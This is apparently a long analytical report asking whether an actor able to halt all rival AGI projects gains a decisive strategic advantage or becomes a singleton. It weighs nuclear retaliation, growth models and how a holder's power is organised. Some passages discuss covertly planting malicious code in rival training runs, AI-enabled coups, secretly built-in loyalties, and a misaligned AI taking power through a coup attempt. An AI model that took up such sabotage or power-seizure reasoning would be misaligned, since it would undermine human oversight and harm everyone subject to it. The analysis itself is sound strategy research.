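A nuclear state could retaliate against a forced halt as well as against an invasion. Suppose an American laboratory can close the Chinese AI projects by force. If it can also prevent China from retaliating, it has taken away China's last defence, and can make demands about Taiwan or trade as easily as about AI. If it can't prevent retaliation, it can't safely close the projects of a government that would fight a nuclear war over them, so its power to halt rivals doesn't extend to such states.

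A veto that worked only in countries without nuclear weapons would leave the race almost as it was, and so would not be a pivotal capability. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and there are important ones in Britain and France, which also have nuclear weapons. The American government would be better placed than a laboratory, because it can close American companies by law, but it would still need either China's consent or some way to survive Chinese retaliation. If a laboratory used the veto, retaliatory missiles would land on the country it was in, so that country's government would have every reason to arrest the staff first.

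The dilemma depends on a nuclear state being willing to go to war over its AI projects, and it may not be. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which they bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has a good chance of winning even if it is weaker. Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him. Goldstein and Salib note that the United States did not threaten nuclear war when Russia invaded Ukraine, and doubt that it could credibly do so over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

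How much a government would risk to keep its AI projects depends on what it thinks AGI will do. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. A government that believed this might take almost any risk to keep its own projects going. A government that agreed with Fearon would expect its nuclear weapons to protect it either way, and might give up its projects with only a protest. So a halt would be easiest to impose on governments that didn't expect AGI to be decisive, and if they were right, the holder would gain rather little from it.

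A state might also be able to defeat a rival without fully neutralising its retaliation. Delaney distinguishes a *decisive* advantage, which would almost certainly get a state what it wanted, from an *overwhelming* one, which would do so with almost no losses to that state. A holder might be sure of defeating China and still lose several cities. Bostrom's definition would still count that as a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale's definition also requires the will to use the advantage, so it would exclude this case if the holder could never accept the loss.

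None of this protects the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally willing to defend them. The transfer argument is strongest for these countries, and Fearon accepts that early users of AGI could gain territory from non-nuclear opponents. Goldstein and Salib expect a state that lost the AGI race to lose the ability to police the world but not to defend its own territory. A holder might therefore dominate most countries without having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Even against weaker countries, military superiority doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

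### Sabotage below the nuclear threshold

The holder might avoid the dilemma by halting projects so gently, or so secretly, that no state would answer with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who wrote another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, is certain that a threshold for nuclear retaliation exists, although neither side could be sure in advance where it lies. He thinks a country could hide or deny small acts of sabotage, but not an air raid. However, an attack small enough to hide probably does less damage, and he says that crippling the large American AI industry with physical attacks would take more than a few small ones.

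*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This was an objection to deterrence by sabotage, the proposal that rival powers keep each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to wreck each other's projects. It applies equally to a quiet pivotal capability, at least one that relies on present-day weapons.

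Sabotage is also hard to keep secret. If each act had a 2% chance of being traced, and the holder needed 100 of them, the chance of all 100 going untraced would be about 13% (0.98^100). Even without tracing any, a government might suspect the holder if its own projects kept failing while the holder's succeeded. Secret sabotage is therefore more plausible as a way to delay every project once than to keep them all halted for years.

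A subtler method might last longer. Delaney mentions planting malicious code in a rival's training runs, so that the rival's government could no longer trust its own models. An AI that made every rival model slightly worse, without anyone noticing, could halt the race without military force. The holder would have to stay hidden for years inside some of the best-protected networks in the world, and whoever can do that can probably also get into banks and power companies. The transfer argument would then hold for almost everything that depends on a network, but not for submarines that can fire without instructions from home. Each time the holder used its access for another purpose, it would also risk exposing the whole operation.

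Such a holder would also have trouble turning its ability to stop AGI projects into general control. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats because everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which stop working once other actors find out. A government can't give in to a threat it doesn't know about, and if the holder announced that it had corrupted every rival's training runs, the rivals would start looking for the malicious code.

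A state might instead expect some rival to pull ahead and prepare to live through it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change. They took the idea partly from the Cold War, when the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry by making sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

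The strategy would make a country's AI projects harder to halt and its armed forces harder to defeat. It might also calm frightened governments. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are confident they could retaliate are less likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. If the leading states adopted the strategy, fewer actors would be able to halt every AGI project. Any that still could would be able to overcome defences that the strongest governments had built to stop them, and it would be much harder to believe that their power was limited to halting AI projects.

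## Whether a monopoly on AI progress grows into dominance

An actor that can't defeat the world's armies might still outgrow the countries that own them. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* relies on this possibility when it claims that halting rivals while continuing oneself leads to dominance. The claim concerns a slow takeoff, in which AI takes months or years to get from human level to far beyond it. Several projects would then be improving at once, and halting the others would put one of them far ahead, which research alone probably would not.

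Halting rival projects needn't involve a war. Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that creates one international AI project, a "CERN for AI" (after the physics laboratory near Geneva), and punishes any country that defects. On his definition, the leaders of the countries running the project would together have a decisive strategic advantage if they had the political will to use it.

The lead grows only if its holder keeps developing AI. A laboratory that destroyed its own chips along with everyone else's would be no further ahead after ten years than on the first day. Self-sustaining machines that destroyed GPUs would have the same effect unless they could recognise and spare their owner's chips. If a government enforced a worldwide ban on AGI and obeyed it too, its lead wouldn't grow either.

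A pivotal act would leave the rest of the rivals' technology alone, and how much this matters depends on how much of future research AI will do. Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026) predicts that advanced AI will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI extends to other technologies that matter to national security. If so, a monopoly on AI progress would become a monopoly on most new weapons and industries. But if experiments and factories are the main limit on progress in those fields, countries stuck with today's models could keep up for a long time.

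### Growth rates and starting size

Suppose the holder produces 1% of the world's output, about as much as the Netherlands, and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. The holder reaches half of the total when (1 + g)^t = 99 × 1.03^t, where g is its growth rate and t is the number of years. This takes about 70 years at 10% growth, 20 years at 30%, and 7 years at 100%. The holder would have to keep its rivals halted throughout that time.

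A company starting with 0.01% of world output, roughly $10 billion a year, would need about twice as long at each rate, or 140, 40 and 14 years.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point about size in 2014, as a guest contributor to Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion he pointed out that even then the team would produce only a modest share of the world's output, about $10 trillion a year, or roughly an eighth of the total at the time. After a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. The leading AI companies are much larger now, and one that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

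Christiano expected small groups to lose mainly because the rest of the world does more research. A small group with better technology still improves more slowly than everybody else combined, unless its advantage is enormous, and it usually earns more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. Halting rival projects would remove the research disadvantage, because nobody else would be doing any, but it would not make the group any bigger. Christiano also thought that if a firm came to dominate the economy, governments were more likely to confiscate its assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

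One participant replied that a project doesn't need half of the world's output, because outmatching the armies of the northern hemisphere would be enough. That may be right, but the argument is then about military force again, and a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons matters more there than its share of output.

### Short leads in a fast-moving field

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study of growth as a route to dominance, cites his argument as a reason to take that route seriously. Kokotajlo thought that since the Industrial Revolution a 30-year lead in technology had sometimes been enough to conquer the world. The Germany of 1939, for example, could probably have beaten all the countries of 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead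 of three years, or even about four months, might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and an AI project could keep its discoveries secret more easily than a whole economy can.

Kokotajlo later realised that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If two cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Similarly, when everyone's research speeds up, the followers need less time to discover what the leader has been hiding. If the leader gets most of its ideas from public research, its lead in time shrinks a great deal. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for instance if one company was doing 30% of the important research when the acceleration began.

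The mistake matters less for a holder that has halted its rivals, because its lead over them grows by a year every year. But the holder would also lose the ideas it got from others. In one of Kokotajlo's illustrations, nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research. If that leader halted everyone else, it would at first advance about a tenth as fast as before. It could regain its old speed only if its own AI could do the work of most of the world's AI researchers.

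### Sytsma's model of self-reinforcing leads

The economist Tobias Sytsma published the RAND study in February 2026. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't catch up soon enough to matter. His model has two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI adoption, hardware and, if investment responds slowly, capital. Sytsma assumes that AGI can do any job a person can.

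The core of the model is a pair of equations. Let x be the gap in technology and z the gap in the use of AI, both expressed as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz

The number a is negative if the follower tends to catch up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The number b is negative because the follower also tends to catch up in using AI. The number β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use. The gaps grow without limit if a + b is positive or if βρ is greater than ab.

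For example, let a and b both be −0.2, so that ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.15, βρ is 0.0225, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 5% a year. If they are both 0.25, βρ is 0.0625, and the gaps eventually grow by about 5% a year, even though the follower is good at copying.

Sytsma did not model a forced halt, but a perfect one would amount to setting a to zero or higher, because the follower could no longer catch up in technology. With a at zero, ab is also zero, so the gaps grow if the leader learns anything from using its AI. In the example with β and ρ at 0.15, gaps that had been closing by 5% a year would instead widen by about 8% a year. This supports Pimpale's claim better than his own essay does. It also confirms his condition, because if the leader froze its own progress too, β would also be zero and the technology gap would not change.

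Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and drew values for the other quantities at random from wide ranges. The gap between leader and follower tended to close in 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the head start. In 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining runs the gap widened so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average about 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the hundredfold gap appeared in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

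Sytsma distinguishes two pathways to this outcome. In the first, better AI directly speeds up AI development. Of the 2,024 runs, 1,942 included this effect, and they took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. The second pathway is slower. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from running it, and earns more as a result. This pathway accounted for 80 of the remaining 82 runs. In the last two, the leader pulled away by learning from use, without being limited by hardware.

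The 51% figure is the share of simulation runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, not the probability that AGI will lead to dominance. Sytsma drew a from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, which meant assuming self-reinforcing AI in about five eighths of the runs. Nearly four fifths of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. So the simulations mostly show how much depends on whether AI progress feeds itself, not whether it does. No historical data exist for β and ρ either, so he let each take any value from 0 to 1.

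He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of chip controls and other restrictions on the leader prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6% of the runs with self-reinforcing AI, but in about two thirds of the others. An actor that had halted its rivals' AI would therefore still have reason to worry about rivals that controlled its supplies, at least if its growth depended on accumulation.

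Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage is not the power to coerce. Whether it turns into political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and the choices people make. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view about the United States and China. Economic growth is one of five mechanisms it proposes through which AGI could shift power between them. The others are influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the resulting political effects.

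A state can lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it, most obviously by losing control of its own AGI. CNAS also stresses that turning the technology into wealth and influence requires somebody to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this may sometimes be unworkable. A monopoly holder could reduce the risk of losing control by developing its AI slowly, since nobody would be racing it, but its lead would then grow slowly too.

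### How large the leads are now

No company has a lead that looks like a monopoly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google was close behind in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, while another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

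Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3 the best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Other estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI put the average at four months in May, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

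The gap in hacking is wider, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This figure may be more relevant to an actor hoping to halt other projects by cyberattack. All these estimates compare released models, and a laboratory may be further ahead with a model it has not released.

Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in the policy. Like Sytsma, it reasons that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI strengthens this effect when it helps to build its successor.

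If a holder froze its rivals three months behind it and kept progressing at its old pace, it would have a 24-month lead after 21 months. By Kokotajlo's original reasoning, that would be equivalent to a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution if AI had made progress 15 times as fast as it was then. If progress were no faster than in the twentieth century, two years would be an ordinary commercial lead.

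### Copying, slow adoption and trade

Stopping rivals' AGI projects does not stop them from copying what the monopoly holder makes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this diffusion the strongest objection to the growth route. Buyers can take robots and chips apart, rivals can train their own models on a commercial model's answers, and spies are hard to keep out. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing per question, made such systems much easier to reproduce. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

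The holder of a lasting veto would be better placed than the leading country that Forethought describes, because it could stop anyone from using stolen algorithms to train a rival AGI. It could do much less to stop other countries from copying products its AI designed, such as a better battery or a new drug. They could copy these without an AGI of their own, and their economies would grow too. The holder could keep its best inventions at home, but then it would lose the income from selling them abroad.

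Slow adoption would also delay the monopoly holder's growth. Earlier transformational technologies took time to have their full economic effect, and RAND has suggested that AI may too. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the countries with the best models won't necessarily gain the most, because labour markets, government finances and public readiness also matter. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

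Countries with halted projects could go on finding uses for the models they already had, which might keep them growing quickly for years. But this would delay the holder by only a few years if it grew at 30% a year. Suppose the rest of the world grew at 10% for the first decade, while it caught up on adoption, and at 3% after that. A holder that started with 1% of world output would then reach half after about 23 years instead of 20. Slow adoption would matter far more if it kept the holder's own growth well below 30%.

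The growth arithmetic also treats the holder as a separate economy, but no laboratory is one and few countries could be. Sytsma's model leaves out trade in goods between the two blocs, and he acknowledges that trade could either widen or narrow the gaps. Forethought notes that no country could make advanced semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. An AGI would supply a great deal of thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be in other countries, so the holder would have to trade to get the most out of its AGI. If this trade raised the rest of the world's growth to 20% a year while the holder grew at 30%, the holder would need about 57 years to reach half of world output.

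Forethought expects that after AGI, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. A country with more than half of world output could then stop trading, accept a temporary loss and still outgrow the rest of the world. A country with less than half would fall behind if the others traded among themselves. This assumes everybody gets AGI at the same time. Whoever kept AGI from the others could start with a smaller share, if they could manage without the others' goods. Forethought suggests that a leading country could also claim resources nobody owns, especially the sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. Those resources would come too late to help a laboratory that still had to buy its chips from Taiwan.

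For a single company, the hardest part would be building machines and factories. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of it would have to double its share nine times to overtake everyone else, which would mean doubling every month if its monopoly lasted only nine more months. Forethought expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, though it later added that faster growth looked more plausible once AI had greatly improved itself. At one doubling a year, the company would need nine years, and its government would see it becoming an industrial power during that time.

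A company that could keep halting rival AI projects might have nine years to grow, because no rival could end its monopoly by building a better AI. But for most of that time it would depend on other countries for materials, parts and customers, and they could refuse to trade until it let their AI projects resume. If it could force them to keep trading, it would already have much of the power that growth was supposed to bring.

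## Whether a holder who does nothing more is already a singleton

Suppose a laboratory could halt every rival project and could also defeat or outgrow every government on Earth, but did neither. Whether that world is already a singleton depends on which part of Bostrom's definition one takes to be essential.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton has two parts: a world order with a single agency at the top, and that agency's powers to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. On the *ability reading*, the powers are the essential part, so an agency that has them makes the world a singleton even if it never uses them. On the *arrangement reading*, which is based on the words "world order", what matters is whether one agency's decisions actually take precedence over everyone else's. The idle laboratory makes the world a singleton on the ability reading,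 but seems not to on the arrangement reading.

### The undetectable enforcer

Bostrom's own words give the ability reading a good deal of support. Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), an article in the Marine Corps University's journal, quotes *Superintelligence* as saying that a singleton is defined by an agency that "can solve all major global coordination problems". The word "can" refers to an ability, and people keep most of their abilities while they aren't using them. A doctor on holiday can still set a broken leg. In Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a singleton may be a "rather minimalist structure" that hardly disturbs anyone's life. It can permit experiments because it keeps the capacity to intervene later if one turns out badly.

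His most useful example is a superintelligent machine that is almost undetectable in everyday life. It enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and leaves everything else alone. People living under it might think their own governments held the highest authority. If this machine is a singleton, the idle laboratory may seem to be one too.

But the machine, unlike the laboratory, has a limit to enforce. Suppose the machine would destroy any engineered plague, and nobody tries to make one for fifty years. The laboratory also does nothing for fifty years. A historian would find no interventions in either case. The only difference is that if somebody had made a plague, the machine would have destroyed it and the laboratory, if it meant what it said, would have let it spread. So a singleton can be completely inactive as long as there is some limit that it would enforce. LessWrong's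 wiki entry *Singleton* includes a similar condition, which a laboratory that would never step in doesn't meet. According to the entry, a singleton can allow many forms of organisation within its domain, though they are "guaranteed to function within strict limits".

Some of Bostrom's other remarks fit the arrangement reading better. He says that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. If Earth could easily conquer the colonies but left them alone, then on the ability reading they would not really be independent, and neither would any country that the idle laboratory could conquer. One can use the word that way, but most people would call a country independent if it made its own laws and nobody interfered.

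He also describes a state or group that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or seize their resources. He says this "might result" in the group forming a singleton. On the ability reading, the group would have formed one as soon as it had the advantage, before it harmed anybody. Grace's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) also separates the question of whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage from whether it will use that advantage to make a singleton. The book treats the American atomic monopoly after the Second World War as an advantage that could have produced a singleton but did not.

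The economist Robin Hanson described the difference well in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK*. He was trying to pin down what Yudkowsky meant by a "winner take all" technology, and suggested that it might leave some local actor with "the option of becoming one kind of Bostromian singleton". The idle laboratory has this option but hasn't used it.

Zweibelson's own account, by contrast, is too narrow. He describes a singleton as having total control of every aspect of a society, including its armed forces and nuclear strategy. That would rule out Bostrom's undetectable machine, which leaves nearly all decisions to the people living under it.

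Ability alone is also too common to define a singleton. In the same 2008 discussion, a commenter called Russell said that if a killer filled a private solar system with victims, a hundred neighbours could point enormous lasers at him and force him to stop. Another commenter, Carl, noted that Bostrom counts a widely shared moral code as a singleton if it provides for its own defence. Russell answered that if the definition was that broad, we were already living in a singleton.

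The world's governments, acting together, already have enough police and soldiers to close every AI laboratory and enough officials to tax everybody, so in one sense the ability exists today. But they lack a way to decide together. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom requires even the loosest singleton to have some decision procedure for settling its internal coordination problems.

The most defensible position lies between the two readings and counts an agency as a singleton if it can reach decisions, has both of Bostrom's powers, and would use them to enforce at least one limit. A laboratory that leaves its rivals alone is therefore a singleton if there is something it would not allow, and most holders would not allow their own overthrow. A laboratory that would let a rival overtake it will eventually lose the ability to prevent threats, and will then not be a singleton on the ability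 reading either. If it would stop the rival at the last moment, it already has a limit in force, even if it has told no one.

### The 2014 exchange about narrow singletons

A laboratory whose power extends only to AI differs from the idle laboratory, which has great power and doesn't use it. Grace's reading group discussed something close to this case in October 2014. Christiano had argued that a small group would need an enormous gain in productivity to outcompete the world. Diego Caleiro, a participant, replied that a singleton might need much less. He suggested that it could specialize in stopping harmful evolutionary pressures "and nothing else". He thought this was the original purpose of the concept in Bostrom's papers.

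Bostrom worried that, through competition, the people or machines that reproduced and worked most efficiently might gradually displace those who spent time on things that make life worth living. A specialist singleton would prevent this and leave politics, trade and war to others.

Christiano replied that a singleton with such a limited capacity "would not be very important", and that he wasn't sure what it would mean. Part of his objection was to the evolutionary story, since he disagreed with Caleiro about how the future would go and what would make it valuable. That part does not apply to AI, because someone who rejects the evolutionary story can still think it matters a great deal who controls the development of AGI.

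His doubt about the meaning is harder to answer. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control evolution, because a country that restrained competition within its own borders would fall behind countries that didn't. He suggested that a singleton might tax the two kinds of agent differently and ban the most dangerous ones. Even for this one job, it would need to collect taxes and enforce laws all over the world. Caleiro's specialist would therefore probably need broad powers to serve its narrow purpose.

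The same may be true of a body that does nothing except prevent AGI. If it relies on inspectors in every country, it needs the power to overrule any government that refuses to admit them. Its powers could be narrow only if its method needed nobody's cooperation, for example if it used self-sustaining machines that destroyed chips.

Sebastian Hagen counted any entity with lasting ultimate power as a singleton, but he was answering a different objection, that the idea of an AI taking over in this way assumed a selfish AI. He replied that the AI's goals could be entirely altruistic and that it might interfere very little. The commenter who had raised the objection then asked how anyone would know that such a singleton existed, and whether people should accept it waging war on a secret project to build a hostile AI.

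Hagen suggested that the AI might value something like letting human development continue and intervening only to block existential catastrophes. Such an AI would not necessarily have to stop the secret project before the project released its system, because with enough of a head start in hardware the AI could contain that system afterwards. It could do this by interfering with machines, without attacking people, so Hagen thought "police action" a better description than war.

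Elsewhere in the discussion, someone argued that for one AGI to remain the only one, it would have to prevent every other AGI project, including any that sought only to survive quietly in some niche. Hagen disagreed, saying that the leading AI could let others exist and keep track of them, provided there was a predictable limit on how much power they could acquire.

Caleiro and Hagen both describe a singleton that does very little, but Caleiro's does little because it lacks the ability to do more, whereas Hagen's could do anything. A holder of the pivotal capability alone resembles Caleiro's specialist, since it can stop AGI projects but may be unable to do much else. Hagen's argument doesn't support calling this holder a singleton, because an actor can't decline to use a power that it lacks. Hagen's ceiling is also a plausible policy for the idle laboratory, which could let its rivals train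 whatever they liked until one of them came close to threatening its lead. The limit would be in force the whole time, though the rivals might not notice it before then.

### Five kinds of holder

The table below applies Bostrom's two powers to five holders and gives the verdict of each reading.

| Holder | Can it prevent every threat to its supremacy? | Can it control taxation, territory and the like? | Ability reading | Arrangement reading |
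|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only block AI | No, because an army could remove it | No | Not a singleton | Not a singleton |
| Could do anything, but is idle | Yes, while it stays ahead | Yes | Singleton | Singleton only if it would enforce some limit |
| Faces states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons | No | Only in countries that can't retaliate | Not a singleton | Not a singleton |
| Two holders, each able to halt the other | No, because each is a threat to the other | Perhaps in weaker countries | Not a singleton unless they can decide as one | Not a singleton unless joint decisions bind both |
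| One holder with divided command | Against outsiders, but not against insiders | Only while its factions agree | Singleton only if it can settle its own disputes | Singleton only if it does settle them and would enforce some limit |

A holder that can only block AI would do poorly at solving the global coordination problems Bostrom lists, which are dangerous arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and the evolutionary pressures that worried Caleiro. The holder could end the race to build AGI and stop anyone else from using superintelligence to impoverish the rest of humanity. It might also slow the other two problems if AI was driving them. But Bostrom's example of a future arms race involves nanotechnology weapons, and the holder could do nothing if states developed those with human engineers.

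Even if nobody, including the holder, could switch off the machines enforcing its ban on AGI, the ban alone would not create a singleton. Bostrom allows that a moral code could be a singleton although nobody runs it, but only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A ban on AGI does not meet that requirement, because it leaves countries free to go to war over other matters.

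The idle holder that could do anything is the only one of the five that clearly has both powers, but the second requires more than overwhelming force. An actor that can destroy any city can extort money, but to collect taxes it must also know what people earn, pursue those who cheat, and replace officials who resign in protest. To do this, a laboratory with overwhelming weapons and a few thousand employees would need AI systems that could do the work of a civil service, or existing governments that obeyed it.

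The ability reading fails because of nuclear retaliation, since a singleton must be able to prevent *any* threat to its existence. A holder that could rule every country except Russia and China would have the largest empire in history, but those two states would remain as other agencies at the highest level. This objection might fail only for an AI that retaliation could not seriously harm.

A pivotal capability can make its holder a singleton only if no one else has it. Suppose an American and a Chinese project can each halt every other project in the world, including each other. Both have the capability as defined, but each can remain supreme only as long as the other chooses not to halt it.

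When two holders can each halt the other's project, the outcome depends on how they would do it. If each relies on its AI, whichever acts first disables the other's ability to respond and becomes the only holder. Each then has a strong reason to act soon, and a single decision may be enough to leave one holder. If each relies on missiles or sabotage teams that would survive the loss of its AI, neither gains by going first, because the other can still halt its project in return. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage hope for this second arrangement, which could last for years without either holder dominating. Adding more holders makes it harder for any of them to dominate.

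The two projects could become a singleton together. Bostrom includes "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the possible forms. According to him, a stable alliance would need to have no outside competitors and to regulate its own affairs so that nobody inside could challenge its basic rules. A treaty between two projects that could still halt each other would not qualify. Bostrom speculates that more advanced beings might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Governments and companies have no comparable way to commit themselves, although they can discourage cheating.

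### Who the holder is

This report has so far treated the laboratory as a single actor, but it has a chief executive, a board, engineers and shareholders, and is subject to the laws of the country it is in. For the laboratory to be a singleton, someone must be able to order the rivals halted and have that order obeyed.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The project must choose whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders, but this "would be the project's choice". Even in that case, the note treats the project as determining what happens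 to the world, much as the ability reading would.

The project in the note could also do far more than halt its rivals. Stopping others from developing superintelligence is one item on a speculative list that includes automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army, and disarming other military powers without bloodshed. So the argument supports calling the second of the five holders a government, but gives little support for calling the first one a government.

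Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government has far more force, can watch what it is doing, and can take it over. This is a problem for the view that a company's abilities alone make it a singleton, even if it does nothing with them. Suppose the American government could seize the company tomorrow but doesn't. If the company's unused ability makes it ruler of the world, then the government's unused ability to seize the company makes the government ruler of the company. The company is a singleton only if it could resist its own government, which is one of the hardest things it would have to do.

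A government would be in a stronger position, though other countries could still threaten war, or withhold equipment its chip factories needed, until they got access to the model. Forethought thinks a consortium of governments would be less vulnerable to this, especially if its members controlled the whole chip supply chain. But a consortium has more parties who can disagree about what to do.

If the holder is a group of people, its members may try to push each other out. According to *Superintelligence*, conspirators able to seize power have to worry about smaller coalitions among themselves as well as infiltrators. Dialogue Review gives the example of a movement in which 60% of the supporters could disenfranchise the other 40%, after which a faction of the 60% might turn on the rest. If a bare majority can shut out everyone else at each stage, a group of 100 shrinks to 51, then 26, 14,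 8, 5, 3 and 2. Members who foresee this have a reason to oppose the first expulsion, even if they are in the majority.

People have usually had some protection against being pushed out, because those who seized power still needed their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. Past coups needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do these jobs and obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone's agreement. In the extreme case, one person might have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that appear to serve an institution.

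Obedient AI would thus make it easier for a divided holder to act as one, but it would also leave fewer people in control. A company might seem to have the pivotal capability when the person who really had it was the chief executive, or an engineer who had tampered with the model. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to answer either to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. Even if it answered to the system of governance, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI was working. If none of that happened, the largest shareholders would have the final say, which Forethought does not find reassuring either.

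The person giving the orders might not be the real holder. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that attempting such a coup makes it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotters must trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and they can't easily have people supervise it. Until the AI disobeys, it may be impossible to tell from outside whether the human or the AI is in charge.

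An AI acting for itself would avoid some of these quarrels. Dialogue Review, following Bostrom, describes it as one coherent entity with no factions to manage. This is partly why Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage to form a singleton. But the AI might not be a single actor. Grace noted in 2014 that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people controlled different copies. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies. If a company sold its AGI to ten thousand customers who each directed their own copies, the copies together might be able to halt every rival project, but no one could order them all to do it.

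## Power that is held but not used

Political theorists were debating unused power long before anyone proposed a pivotal act. They wrote about senators, employers and slave owners, but the same question applies to a laboratory that could halt its rivals and leaves them alone. Some theorists would say the laboratory has no power until something changes because of it, while others would say it already dominates everyone it could interfere with.

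### Dahl and changes in behaviour

The political scientist Robert Dahl set the terms of the modern debate in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who silently commands every driver to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

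Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor asks politely, the chance is still 1%, but if the professor threatens to fail him, it rises to 99%. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl would call the professor's right to fail him the base of this power. He thought a base was "inert, passive" until someone exploited it, for example by making a threat. He also required that the powerful actor do something before the other responds. On a literal reading, the idle laboratory therefore has a base for power over its rivals but no power yet.

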